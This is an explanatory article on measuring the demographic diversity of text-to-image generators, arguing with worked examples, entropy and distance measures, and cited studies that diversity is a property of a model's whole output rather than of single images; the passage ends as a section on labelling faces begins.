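# Measuring the demographic diversity of text-to-image models, and why it is a property of the whole output

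## An image generator as a source of many images

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a short written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, OpenAI's GPT Image and Google's Gemini image models. People often use these models to make pictures of other people, usually without describing their appearance in the prompt. Someone who types "a photo of a doctor" gets a doctor with a particular face, skin tone, apparent age and apparent gender, although the prompt mentions none of these. If they run the same prompt a hundred times, they can count how many of the doctors look like women or have dark skin. The model's demographic diversity is how widely the people in that whole collection of images are spread across demographic groups.

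The same model can produce a different mix of people under different settings, so "generator" here means a model together with its sampling settings.

### From noise to a face

Most current image models are diffusion models, according to *Premier* (2026), a paper on personalised image generation. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that diffusion models could produce high-quality pictures. In training, they mix random noise into a real image over 1,000 small steps, until nothing of the picture is left. The network receives a noisy version from a randomly chosen step and learns to estimate the noise in it.

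Making a new picture runs the other way. The computer starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and for each step $t$ from the last down to the first it calculates

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad b_t = (1-\alpha_t)\big/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $b_t$ is the fraction of it to subtract, $\alpha_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ are fixed numbers that set the noise level at step $t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise, which is left out at the final step. Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise, rescales the result, and adds the fresh noise. In a text-to-image model the network also takes the prompt as input, so the same noise produces an image of a doctor with one prompt and a horse with another.

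Developers can also add a guidance term, which steers each step towards what the user wants (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Strong guidance usually makes the images match the prompt more closely and vary less, which is one reason to count the settings as part of the generator.

The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that initialises it. If the prompt and settings stay the same, a new seed gives a new picture. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested how much the seed affects the image. In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 2.0 started on one seed and switched to another partway through. The starting noise largely fixed the content of the image, and the noise from later steps had no visible effect. The paper also studied about 46 million images, generated by two models from 1,024 seeds and some 22,500 prompts.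 Some seeds gave greyscale pictures whatever the prompt, and objects tended to keep their place and size across similar prompts with the same seed.

Some generators work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL-E as a diffusion model but 4o image generation as an autoregressive one. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece and, as *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains, draws each piece at random given the pieces before it. Randomness therefore enters throughout generation rather than mainly at the start.

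The difference between the two designs hardly matters for counting people, because in both, each request is one draw from a set of probabilities that training and settings have fixed. Lai and colleagues likewise define generative models as networks that learn a probability distribution from which one can then draw new examples. The output distribution of a generator is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible image for a prompt or a set of prompts. It is like a loaded die with an enormous number of faces. Nobody can read off the probabilities by inspecting the die, so the only practical way to estimate them is to throw it many times.

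Generating many images does not guarantee variety. *Generative Models* (2026), a general survey, credits diffusion models with strong diversity because independent runs produce distinct data. But *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that images from different seeds may still look alike. Both can be right, because a hundred seeds give a hundred different pictures, all of which may show a white man of about forty in a white coat.

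### What the prompt leaves open

A writer can mention a doctor in English without indicating the doctor's gender, but a photograph of the doctor's face can't leave it out. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) trace much of the risk of bias to this difference between words and pictures. They argue that when a prompt omits a detail, a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data, so "a boss addressing workers" might produce a boss with masculine features. This is a position paper, and they present the claim as an expectation, without counting generated images to test it.

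They propose two remedies. The first, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", keeps the picture as vague as the prompt, for example with a stick figure, a blurred background, or a doctor seen from behind. The second, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", accepts that each picture will be specific and requires a set of pictures that covers the possible readings of the prompt. Gender in pictures of doctors is then judged by whether the set is too narrow, not by any single image. Every study that counts people in generated images relies on some version of this idea.

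A prompt is called neutral if its wording asks for a person without stating gender, race, age or skin tone. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave four such prompts to the January 2026 versions of two commercial systems and made 400 images per prompt with each system. For "a human being, photorealistic", 99.2% of the people from GPT Image 1.5 looked like men, compared with 13.5% from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Changing the phrase to "someone" lowered the GPT Image figure to 27.5%. The mix therefore depends on the system as well as the wording, and switching to a near-synonym can reverse it.

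The person in a generated image does not exist, and so has no actual gender or ancestry. Researchers instead record perceived attributes, meaning the gender, race, age or skin tone that a viewer or classifier assigns to the depicted person. Balestri accordingly treats the labels as perceived presentation rather than identity.

### Three questions about the same hundred doctors

Suppose that a model generates a hundred images for "a photo of a doctor", and 80 show people who look like men and 20 show people who look like women. We can ask three different questions about these images, and writers on the subject often confuse the three.

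Diversity is how varied the people in a set of generated images are, and it can be measured from that set alone. With two groups, a 50 to 50 split is the most diverse result, 100 to 0 is the least, and 80 to 20 lies in between.

Representation is whether the group shares in a generator's output match the shares they ought to match. Measuring it requires a reference distribution, a set of group shares from outside the output to compare against. Compared with equal shares, the invented generator shows 30 percentage points too few women. Compared with American surgeons, 22% of whom are women in the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown (2026) use in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, it is almost exact. Output can also match the reference without being diverse. In the same statistics, 87% of registered nurses are women, so a generator that drew 87 women among 100 nurses would match the workforce exactly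 but show little variety.

The data don't determine which reference is correct. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) lets the user declare one: equal shares, published statistics or a target of their own. The researchers then measure how close the images come to it. In their example of a doctor, a language model asked to find real-world shares returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, whereas equal shares would be 25% each. A generator that moved towards one of these targets could easily move away from the other. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which presents a more general measure, also lists finding references that suit the context as an open problem.

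The third question is how a group is portrayed when it appears, and "stereotyping" is the best word for that. The 20 women might all be young and smiling beside a child's bed while the men study brain scans, and counting the men and women would not reveal this. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of how users experience Stable Diffusion's pictures, draws on an older list of harms that separates stereotyping from erasure, a group's lack of representation.

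In practice, stereotyping and a lack of diversity can overlap. Participants in *Going PLACES* (2026), a project that had people in the Global South probe image models for failures, reported that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" yielded only North Indian ceremonies. The project classifies this as stereotyping, but it is equally a lack of diversity, since one image of a North Indian wedding is unobjectionable and the problem is that the prompt yielded no other kind. Gupta and Brown use "stereotype" differently. Their "stereotype score" is the distance between the percentage of men and 50, so it measures representation against equal shares and, with only two groups, diversity too. The score ignores which gender is overrepresented. Women made up 31% of the hair stylists generated by the model SDXL, compared with 92% of those in the American workforce, so the model scores 19 for a skew that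 runs against the stereotype.

### The five steps of a measurement

Studies that count people use the same procedure, whatever their size. Gupta and Brown used 100 images per occupation for each model, as in the doctor example. They covered 20 occupations and four generations of Stable Diffusion, none newer than 2024, for a total of 8,000 images.

1. Choose the prompts. "A photo of a doctor" is one phrasing among many, and Gupta and Brown used five per occupation, including "a headshot of a …" and "a person working as a …". The percentage of men varied between phrasings with an average standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 points, depending on the model. Each phrasing had only 20 images, however. If the true share were one half, chance alone would scatter such percentages by about 11 points, so much of this apparent sensitivity to wording may be noise.

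2. Sample the images. With 100 independent draws and a true share near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way; with 400 it is about 5. Gupta and Brown reused the same 20 seeds under all five phrasings. That makes comparisons between prompts cleaner, but their hundred images then go back to 20 seeds, and if a seed that yields a man under one phrasing tends to do so under the others, the real margin is wider than the stated one. The research on seeds described above makes this a fair worry, though it examined style and layout and not gender. Balestri left the seeds free, as an ordinary user would.

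3. Label each image. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, which assigned every picture to "man" or "woman". One of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels. Any error at this step passes straight into the result.

4. Count. Over all 8,000 images 76.4% of the people looked like men. Pooled figures of this kind need care. In Balestri's study the two systems together produced 61.5% women, which sounds like a mild tilt, but one system produced 93.7% and the other 29.4%. The pooled figure describes neither generator.

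5. Compare with a reference. Women are 48% of American scientists and made up between 1% and 18% of the generated ones, depending on the model, so the shortfall is large by either equal shares or the workforce. Cleaners are harder. The models drew 8% to 20% women. That is 9 to 21 points too few if "cleaner" means a janitor (29% women) and 69 to 81 points too few if it means a maid or housekeeper (89%). The direction holds in both cases, but the size of the gap depends mostly on how one translates a word into a statistical category.

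The last step also requires both sides of the comparison to use the same groups. Nizam and Davis take their targets from statistics on race but measure skin tone in the images because, they argue, appearance alone is not a reliable guide to race. Race and skin tone do not correspond one to one, so they calculate a numerical error only for targets set in skin tones and report the direction of change for the rest.

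### One image at a time

A single image provides only one data point about the demographics of a generator's output. An image of a female doctor could have come from a generator that shows women in 5% of its images of doctors or from one that shows them in 95%, and examining the image more closely would not help distinguish between the two.

This makes it difficult to find out where a generator's tendencies come from. Tracing an output to training data means working out which training images were responsible for it, or roughly how the output would have differed without them. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier tracing methods for diffusion models do this for one given image, whereas demographic diversity is a property of the distribution the model has learned. What can we say about a generator's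 diversity, on what evidence, and how much do we miss by looking at its images one at a time?

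## Why diversity belongs to the whole output and not to one image

Two generators could draw exactly the same doctors and differ only in how often they draw each gender. Generator A might draw men and women equally often, while generator B draws a man 95 times in 100.

If we see one picture of a man and think generators A and B are equally likely to have made it, the probability that B made it rises from 50% to about 66%, because B draws men 1.9 times as often as A. A picture of a woman would be stronger evidence, because A draws women ten times as often as B. The best rule is to guess B for a man and A for a woman, which is right 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Even that overstates how much we can learn from one picture, because we already knew how often each generator draws men and women. If we see ten pictures and all of them show men, the odds in favour of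 B are about 600 to 1.

### Global and per-image properties

Lin and colleagues define a global property as any function $\mathcal{F}: \Theta \to \mathbb{R}$ that takes a generative model (one point in the space $\Theta$ of possible models) and returns a single number summarising the distribution it has learned. The share of women among the doctors a generator depicts is a global property. A local property (called a "per-image property" here) is a function of a model and one particular image, such as the image's pixels or its match to the prompt.

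The definition, read literally, would allow numbers that have nothing to do with the output, such as how many of the network's weights are zero. The narrower definition in *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) is the one to use for diversity, because it applies $\mathcal{F}$ directly to the model's output distribution. Two networks that produce the same images with the same probabilities therefore get the same number, even if they differ internally.

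The distinction between local and global explanations comes from supervised learning, where a model predicts a known answer for each input, such as a diagnosis from a patient's record. Lin and colleagues cite *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) for this distinction. A local explanation covers the prediction for one patient, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across the whole dataset, such as how much worse its predictions get without the patients' ages.

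In supervised learning, the usual global quantity is the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, where $\ell$ measures how far the prediction $f(X)$ is from the right answer $Y$. This is the average of the individual patients' losses. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that the same holds for explanations. The global importance of a feature, calculated with the Shapley value (a rule for dividing credit), equals the average of its importance for each prediction. Going through the patients one at a time and averaging the results is therefore a slow but correct way to calculate either global figure.

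If diversity worked like that, we could measure a generator's diversity one image at a time and average the results. Whether we can do this depends on which measure of diversity we choose.

### Shares, entropy and distance

Let $p_k$ be the share of a generator's images that show a person from perceived group $k$, out of $K$ groups. If $g(x)$ is the group that a viewer or classifier assigns to image $x$, then

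$$p_k = \Pr\big(g(x) = k\big)$$

Entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

It is zero if every image falls in one group and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all shares are equal. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Total variation distance compares the shares with a reference distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - q_k|$$

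It is the fraction of images that would have to change group for the output to match the reference. For the two generators of doctors, and two more extreme ones, the figures are:

| Generator | Share of women | Entropy (nats) | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 5% | 0.199 | 0.45 |
| Men only | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Women only | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common groups, which is 2 for A and about 1.2 for B.

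Studies also use several related measures. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares the racial mix of generated workers with equal shares over six groups, using both total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$. When the reference is equal shares, the divergence equals $\ln K - H$, so a generator with higher entropy has lower divergence. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) uses a "Fairness Score", which is total variation distance from equal shares, rescaled so that a perfectly even output gets 1 and an output with a single group gets 0. Generator A would score 1 and generator B 0.1. All of these measures need a list of groups, unlike the Vendi Score, which is calculated from the similarity between images.

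### Why no fixed score per image adds up to entropy

If we label each picture of a woman 1 and each picture of a man 0, the share of women is the mean of the labels. A picture's label doesn't depend on what else the generator draws, just as a patient's loss doesn't depend on who else is in the dataset.

Entropy can also be written as the average of $-\ln p_{g(x)}$ over the generator's images. This quantity measures how rare the group in image $x$ is among all those images, so we can't calculate it for one image without knowing the groups' shares. The same picture of a woman counts for 0.693 if A generated it and 3.00 if B did. A picture of a man from B counts for 0.05.

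No fixed score for each image can average out to the entropy, as the last two rows of the table prove. The men-only generator has an entropy of zero, so images of men would have to score zero on average. The same is true for images of women. An equal mixture of the two generators would therefore also average zero, but its entropy is 0.693. Total variation distance can't be an average of fixed image scores either. Both single-gender generators are 0.5 away from equal shares, so their mixture would have to average 0.5, but its distance is 0.

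We can partly get around this by freezing B's current shares and using the resulting rarity scores, 0.05 for a man and 3.00 for a woman, to predict the effect of a change. If the share of women rises from 5% to 6%, the predicted gain is 0.029 nats and the true gain is 0.028. If it rises to 50%, the predicted gain is 1.32 nats but the true gain is 0.49, and the predicted total is more than twice the maximum entropy for two groups. So per-image scores can predict changes in diversity, but only near the distribution they came from, which someone must measure first.

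Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction among measures of image quality. Some are averages of a score that each image has, such as CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt. Others are "distributional", such as FID, which compares the statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of real ones. The share of women is the first kind of measure, and entropy is the second. Both are global properties, but adding one picture affects them differently. Adding a picture of a woman always raises the share of women, but it raises the diversity of B and lowers the diversity of a generator that already draws mostly women.

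### A test by training

Onoda and colleagues proved this point as a theorem and then tested it in an experiment. They wanted to make generators more diverse through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. They asked whether to score single images or sets of images.

Their score for a set of $k$ images is, in its simplest form, the number of groups that appear in it at least once. For independent images its expected value is

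$$\sum_{d=1}^{K} \big[1 - (1 - p_d)^k\big]$$

With $k = 1$, this score is always 1 because a picture of one person covers one group. Every generator, including A and B, ties, so the score provides no training signal. With $k = 2$, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.095, where 0.5 and 0.095 are the chances that the two pictures show different genders. For every $k$ above 1, the score is highest only when the groups have equal shares. This kind of diversity therefore needs at least two images to appear.

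The first test used an artificial problem with nine categories and very uneven starting shares. Training on single outputs left the Fairness Score unchanged, while training on sets of four or more brought it close to 1. Rewarding one favoured category did change the distribution, but it concentrated the probability on that category. Similarly, rewarding generator B for each picture of a woman would move its output towards equal shares and then past them.

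The same comparison on real generators gave similar results. Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to cover five perceived racial categories. They tested it on 200 occupations with 16 images each, and labelled the images with FairFace, a classifier not used in training. The Fairness Score was 0.494 before training, 0.521 after training on single images and 0.771 after training on sets. For FLUX.1-dev, the corresponding scores were 0.387, 0.364 and 0.581.

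The small rise from 0.494 to 0.521 doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem assumes that every image has exactly one label, but training used graded scores and rescaled them within each batch, so each image's score carried a little information about the other images. A more serious limit is that automatic classifiers supplied all the labels. Still, the two conditions used the same training data, number of images and reward model, and differed only in the unit of scoring.

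### One prompt or many

So far "the output" has meant the images for one prompt. Studies usually pool the images from many prompts, and the pool can look diverse even when no single prompt produces a diverse set.

Suppose that a generator draws every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, and that half of the images come from each prompt. Women make up 50% of the pool and its entropy is 0.693, the same as for generator A. Yet someone who asks for a nurse will never see a man. The following identity separates the two situations. If $\pi(c)$ is the fraction of images made with prompt $c$, then

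$$H(G) = \sum_c \pi(c)\, H(G \mid c) + I(G; C)$$

The left side is the entropy of perceived group $G$ in the pool. The first term on the right is the average entropy within a prompt. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the group. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each prompt's shares from the pool's shares. For the nurses and engineers, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.693. These values would be swapped if both occupations were half women. Most cases lie in between. With nurses 90% women and engineers 90% men, the pool still has 0.693 nats of entropy, of which 0.325 is within prompts and 0.368 is between them.

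Two of Balestri's prompts for GPT Image 1.5 produced 99.2% and 27.5% men. In an equal mix of images from the two prompts, 63% of the people look like men, and the entropy is 0.657 nats, close to the maximum. Slightly more than half of that entropy, 0.340 nats, comes from the difference in wording between the prompts.

A result from Onoda and colleagues may have the same cause. After training on sets, the model produced all five racial categories in only 19% of the 16-image batches for a single occupation. A generator that produced each category with equal probability would do so in 86%. The pooled score of 0.771 had suggested a more mixed output. Either many occupations were still skewed, in directions that partly cancelled out when pooled, or one category remained rare everywhere. We can't tell which from the pooled score.

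So it makes sense to think of a generator as having a separate output distribution for every prompt. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) defines a text-to-image model this way, as a function from prompts to distributions over images. To find out whether the prompt "nurse" covers men without labelling anyone, the paper compares the distribution of images for "nurse" with the distribution for "man nurse". If one nurse in ten is a man, and those men look like the ones that "man nurse" produces, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.9. A generator is "representationally balanced" if, for each group $i$, this distance is at most $1 - v_i$, where $v_i$ is the minimum share someone has chosen for the group. Requiring at least 30% men would mean a distance of at most 0.7.

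The definition suits invented people, but distances between distributions of whole images are much harder to estimate than each group's share. Any other difference between the pictures for "nurse" and "man nurse", such as lighting or background, also increases the distance.

Kuchlous and colleagues prove that if a model's internal code for "nurse" is close enough to its code for "woman nurse", the output can't be balanced. They call that degree of closeness an extremely strong requirement, so they also trained a small model from scratch. Its training images were balanced, but its code for "nurse" was closer to "woman" and its code for "philosopher" was closer to "man". Most of the nurses it drew were women, and most of the philosophers were men. A generator's output can therefore be skewed even when its training images are balanced.

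### Sharpening a blurred face

Some of the most careful thinking about whole outputs predates today's image generators. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) studied programs that sharpen blurred photographs. One such program, PULSE, had turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man.

They explain the failure with cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and the blur is so heavy that even the most catlike smudge is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given smudge is a dog is then at least

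$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If a dog is more likely than a cat for every input, a program that always gives the most probable answer draws a dog every time. Each picture is the best guess for its input, but the set contains no cats. That fault belongs to the set as a whole, so examining the pictures one by one would not reveal it.

What would a fair program do instead? Write $x^*$ for the true image, $y$ for its blurred version and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction. Jalal and colleagues define four conditions on groups $c_i$:

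- Representation demographic parity (RDP): $\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid x^* \in c_i)$ is the same for every group. Cats come out as cats as often as dogs come out as dogs.
- Proportional representation (PR): $\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i) = \Pr(x^* \in c_i)$. The output has the same group shares as the input.
- Conditional proportional representation (CPR): $\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid y) = \Pr(x^* \in c_i \mid y)$. The shares match for each blurred image separately.
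- Symmetric pairwise error (SPE): as many cats turn into dogs as dogs into cats.

The first two conflict whenever one group is a majority and the blur can hide which group an animal belongs to. Suppose the program gets the same fraction $e$ of each species wrong, as RDP requires. Then $0.8e$ of all animals change from dog to cat, and $0.2e$ change from cat to dog. The output stays 80% dogs only if $e$ is zero, which means perfect reconstruction.

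RDP also depends on how the groups are defined. A South Asian face reconstructed as East Asian is an error if the two are separate groups, but not if both count as Asian. Jalal and colleagues prove that when a blurred image could come from either group, no program can satisfy RDP under both groupings at once. Satisfying it under every possible grouping again requires perfect reconstruction.

Entropy also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose the people in a generator's images are 50% White, 25% South Asian and 25% East Asian. The split is even if the groups are White and Asian, but uneven if South Asian and East Asian people are counted separately. Making the three shares equal would make the two-group split uneven, so any report that a generator is close to equal shares depends on the choice of groups.

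CPR avoids the problem. A program satisfies it by drawing a sharp image at random, with each possible image's chance equal to its probability given the blurred one. Jalal and colleagues call this posterior sampling. They prove that it satisfies CPR for every grouping without knowing the groupings, and that it is the only method that does so. CPR also guarantees SPE and PR.

Jalal and colleagues compared PULSE with posterior sampling on images of 125 cats and 500 dogs, using a model trained on the same 20 to 80 mix. When reconstructing images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 cats into dogs and 10 dogs into cats. Posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong, which kept the overall shares nearly intact, but 56% of cats and 12% of dogs still came out as the wrong species. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, since the same number of errors affects a larger share of the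 smaller group. Their conditions also don't account for whether one group's reconstructions look worse than the other's.

A text prompt is a bit like a very blurred photograph, since both leave many features of the image open. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) applies the same definitions to newer sharpening programs and treats low-resolution pictures and sentences as two kinds of condition on a generator. It also warns that demanding diversity alone can be too strict, because the condition may fix some features. For example, a prompt for a grandmother should not produce images of men.

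RDP and SPE do not carry over to text-to-image models because they refer to the real person in a blurred photograph, and a prompt like "a doctor" has no such person behind it. PR and CPR still make sense if we supply a reference distribution, with PR applied to the whole pool of images and CPR to each prompt. The generator that draws only female nurses and male engineers satisfies PR against a reference pool of half men and half women, but it violates CPR as long as some real nurses are men.

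### Diversity and inclusion in a set of search results

*Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) addresses the related problem of choosing a few results, such as stock photographs, from a larger collection. It defines heterogeneity as variety of any kind, diversity as variety in attributes tied to social power, such as gender and race, and inclusion as how well the results represent one particular user. It measures diversity by how close the results are to a target distribution.

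For diversity, they first give each attribute a "presence score", which in its simplest form is 1 if the attribute's share reaches a chosen lower bound and 0 otherwise. They then combine these scores by taking the minimum, average or maximum. If the bound is 40% for both men and women, generator A scores 1 under all three rules. Generator B scores 0 under the minimum, 0.5 under the average and 1 under the maximum, so the result depends on the choice of rule as well as the data.

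Their worked example has three photographs of scientists, each showing one woman. Each photograph has a diversity score of 0, because one person can have only one form of each attribute. A single image therefore can't be diverse, but it can include a particular user or fail to. For a user who is a 70-year-old woman with the darkest of six skin types, the three photographs have inclusion scores of 0.81, 0.73 and 0.76, averaged over gender, skin and age.

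However, Mitchell and colleagues' formulas have a flaw, because they define the diversity of a set as a function of the diversity scores of its images. Taken literally, this definition gives 0 to any set of portraits, even one of 50 men and 50 women, because each portrait scores 0. The sensible reading, which their notation also permits, is to calculate each group's share of the whole set first and then score those shares. Scoring each image and then aggregating seems natural and works for inclusion, but it doesn't work for diversity.

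To check the concepts against people's judgments, they also had crowdworkers compare pairs of image sets for eight occupations. In the 491 valid responses, people rated the sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive highest on both qualities. But the crowdworkers didn't fully separate the two ideas, and judged the sets designed to be diverse but not inclusive to be more inclusive than diverse.

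Mitchell and colleagues also warn that counting any groups one attribute at a time can hide missing combinations. If a Black woman asks for film recommendations, and half the films she gets have Black men in them and half have white women, then race and gender are each evenly split, but nobody in the results is a Black woman. Two of the four combinations of race and gender are missing, and the joint entropy is 0.693 out of a possible 1.386.

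### Pictures of several people

Diversity within an image of a group is a property of that image, which is an exception to the argument so far. For example, a photograph of ten doctors may show five women or none, and anyone can count them without seeing another picture.

The exception applies only to images that show more than one person. The identity for prompts also holds for images. When everyone in a generator's images is pooled, the total entropy equals the average entropy within an image plus the mutual information between image and group. The first term is always zero for portraits, so any diversity must lie between images. For crowds, diversity can lie within images or between them. One generator might draw five men and five women every time, while another draws ten men in half of its images and ten women in the rest. Both draw equal numbers of men and women overall, but only the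 first draws mixed images.

A picture of five men and five women is still one sample of the crowds a model can generate. How often the model generates such a crowd is a property of its whole output. The ten people in the picture are also not independent samples, so a study that counts them as ten has less evidence than it appears to have.

### Harm in one picture

A single image can demean a group by itself. A caricature is offensive regardless of what the generator's other images show. Diversity is a property of the whole output, but many other properties, including offensiveness, can be judged from one image.

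High diversity doesn't rule out stereotyping either. Mitchell and colleagues note that a set of images can raise its diversity score by containing diverse stereotypes. They show a set of results for "construction worker" that includes several genders and skin colours. The men work on realistic modern sites, while women and others appear as toys, clip art and historical nostalgia.

Some stereotypes, however, appear only when a pattern repeats across images, as with the Indian weddings that were all North Indian. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a search for work clothing that returns men's clothes in many colours but women's clothes only in pink. Finding such a stereotype requires counting across the whole set of images, just as finding a shortage of women does.

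### The few images that one user sees

Each user sees only a small part of a generator's output. Someone who asks for four doctors gets four pictures, and may reasonably not care what everyone else got. Jalal and colleagues raise this objection to their own global conditions, noting that individual users "may not be mollified" to learn that the system represents other members of their group well. This is one reason they prefer CPR, which also lets a dissatisfied user run the program again and get a different result.

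The output distribution determines what small batches tend to look like. If the images are independent, a group with share $p$ appears at least once in $M$ images with probability $1 - (1-p)^M$. Four doctors from generator B are all men 81% of the time, compared with 6% for generator A. Even a batch of 16 images from B has no women 44% of the time. So when a user never sees a female doctor, this results from the shares, but that user's four images are weak evidence of what the shares are.

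A service doesn't have to generate the images in a batch independently. It could return two men and two women every time. Its share of women would be the same as A's, but its users would have a different experience. Diversity is then a property of the distribution over batches, and the shares alone don't describe it.

Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, go further and set rules for the order in which images appear. They treat everything a service produces as one endless sequence and require each group to reappear within a set number of relevant images, $\beta$. With $K$ groups, this keeps the difference between any two shares to at most $1 - K/\beta$. If the groups are men and women and the limit is ten, the shares could still be 90% and 10%. The rule mainly prevents long runs. Generator A is perfectly even but would eventually break the rule,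 since ten independent images all show men about once in 1,000 tries. Only a system that keeps track of its previous images can always satisfy the rule, and Cheng and colleagues built one that adds wording to the user's prompt when a group is nearly overdue.

### The prompts that people type

If half of the users ask for "a female doctor" and half for "a male doctor", the images will be balanced even if the generator draws only men for "a doctor". Cheng and colleagues therefore distinguish the fairness of the sequence of images a service produces from the fairness of the generator, which they judge with neutral prompts. The fairness of the sequence depends on what users ask for, so it can change quickly even when the model stays the same.

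The weights $\pi(c)$ in the entropy identity express the same dependence. Lu and colleagues likewise write a model's overall output as a mixture of its outputs for each prompt, weighted by how common the prompts are in the training data. Equal weights, or weights taken from real traffic, would be just as legitimate. The generator described earlier produces a pool as lopsided as B's when 95% of requests are for nurses and the rest are for engineers, and a pool as even as A's when the two are requested equally. There is no diversity within a prompt in either case.

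This objection is valid, and it means that a generator's diversity can only be described for named prompts. But diversity is still a property of a set of images, not of a single image. In a small comparison, Cheng and colleagues found that ChatGPT with DALL-E 3 mixed men and women well when asked for successful business leaders and poorly when asked for poor people. The Chinese system GLM-4 drew almost only white people for prompts about overweight people. The sets had too few images to give precise shares, but each finding describes a whole set and couldn't be seen in any one image from it.

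## Inferring gender, race and skin tone in pictures of people who do not exist

Most of the measures of diversity described so far rely on labels of perceived attributes, so they are reliable only if the labels are. Researchers can check labels for photographs of real people by asking those people about their gender or race. They can't do this for generated images, so they have judged accuracy by comparing labels with the judgments of human raters, the gender and race specified in the prompt, or labels assigned by the inventor of a skin-tone scale. A labelling method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

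### What the categories leave out

Most studies of gender in generated images use two categories, according to a survey by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*. This is often because most available programs can only label a person "man" or "woman". These programs put an androgynous face in one of the two groups, so a study that relies on them can't detect that a generator never draws androgynous people. It would give a perfect diversity score to a generator that draws half its people as conventional men and half as conventional women.

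*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) gave its human raters a third option, "ambiguous". That helps with androgynous faces, but neither it nor any other visual category can count non-binary people, who may look like men, like women or like neither.

Racial categories have the same weakness. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) sort faces into White, Black, Asian and Hispanic/Latino to compare them with the American census. They acknowledge that race has no scientific definition and that people in different places draw the lines differently. The census does not classify Hispanic as a race, and Hispanic people can have any appearance. Native American and Pacific Islander people go into "other" with everyone else who doesn't fit. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of audits,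 points out that studies that combine categories usually cover only gender and race.

Critics object that sorting faces this way also lends credibility to the categories. Balestri concedes much of this, calling racial taxonomies "socially constructed and historically fraught", and uses them only to describe what commercial systems produce.

The auditors' main reply is that people discriminate by appearance. An employer who prefers light-skinned applicants responds to how they look, regardless of how they identify. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, cite research linking perceived skin tone to wages, education and health in the United States. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, cite a study of African American siblings in which those with darker skin, especially women, had poorer educational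 and marital outcomes. Schumann and colleagues conclude that the right label depends on the question. Self-reports suit questions about how a system treats its users, and perceived attributes suit questions about what pictures show, including generated ones.

Mucher and colleagues also expect American law to permit labelling invented faces, because doing so gives nobody a benefit or a burden. Constitutional limits on racial classification concern sorting people to hand out benefits or burdens. Courts have long accepted the use of testers to detect discrimination in housing and employment, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

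The appeal to appearance is convincing only for groups that viewers think they recognise by sight. An audit can't conclude from a low count of any other group that such people are missing from a generator's output.

### Four ways to label a face

Wu and colleagues' survey describes four methods in common use.

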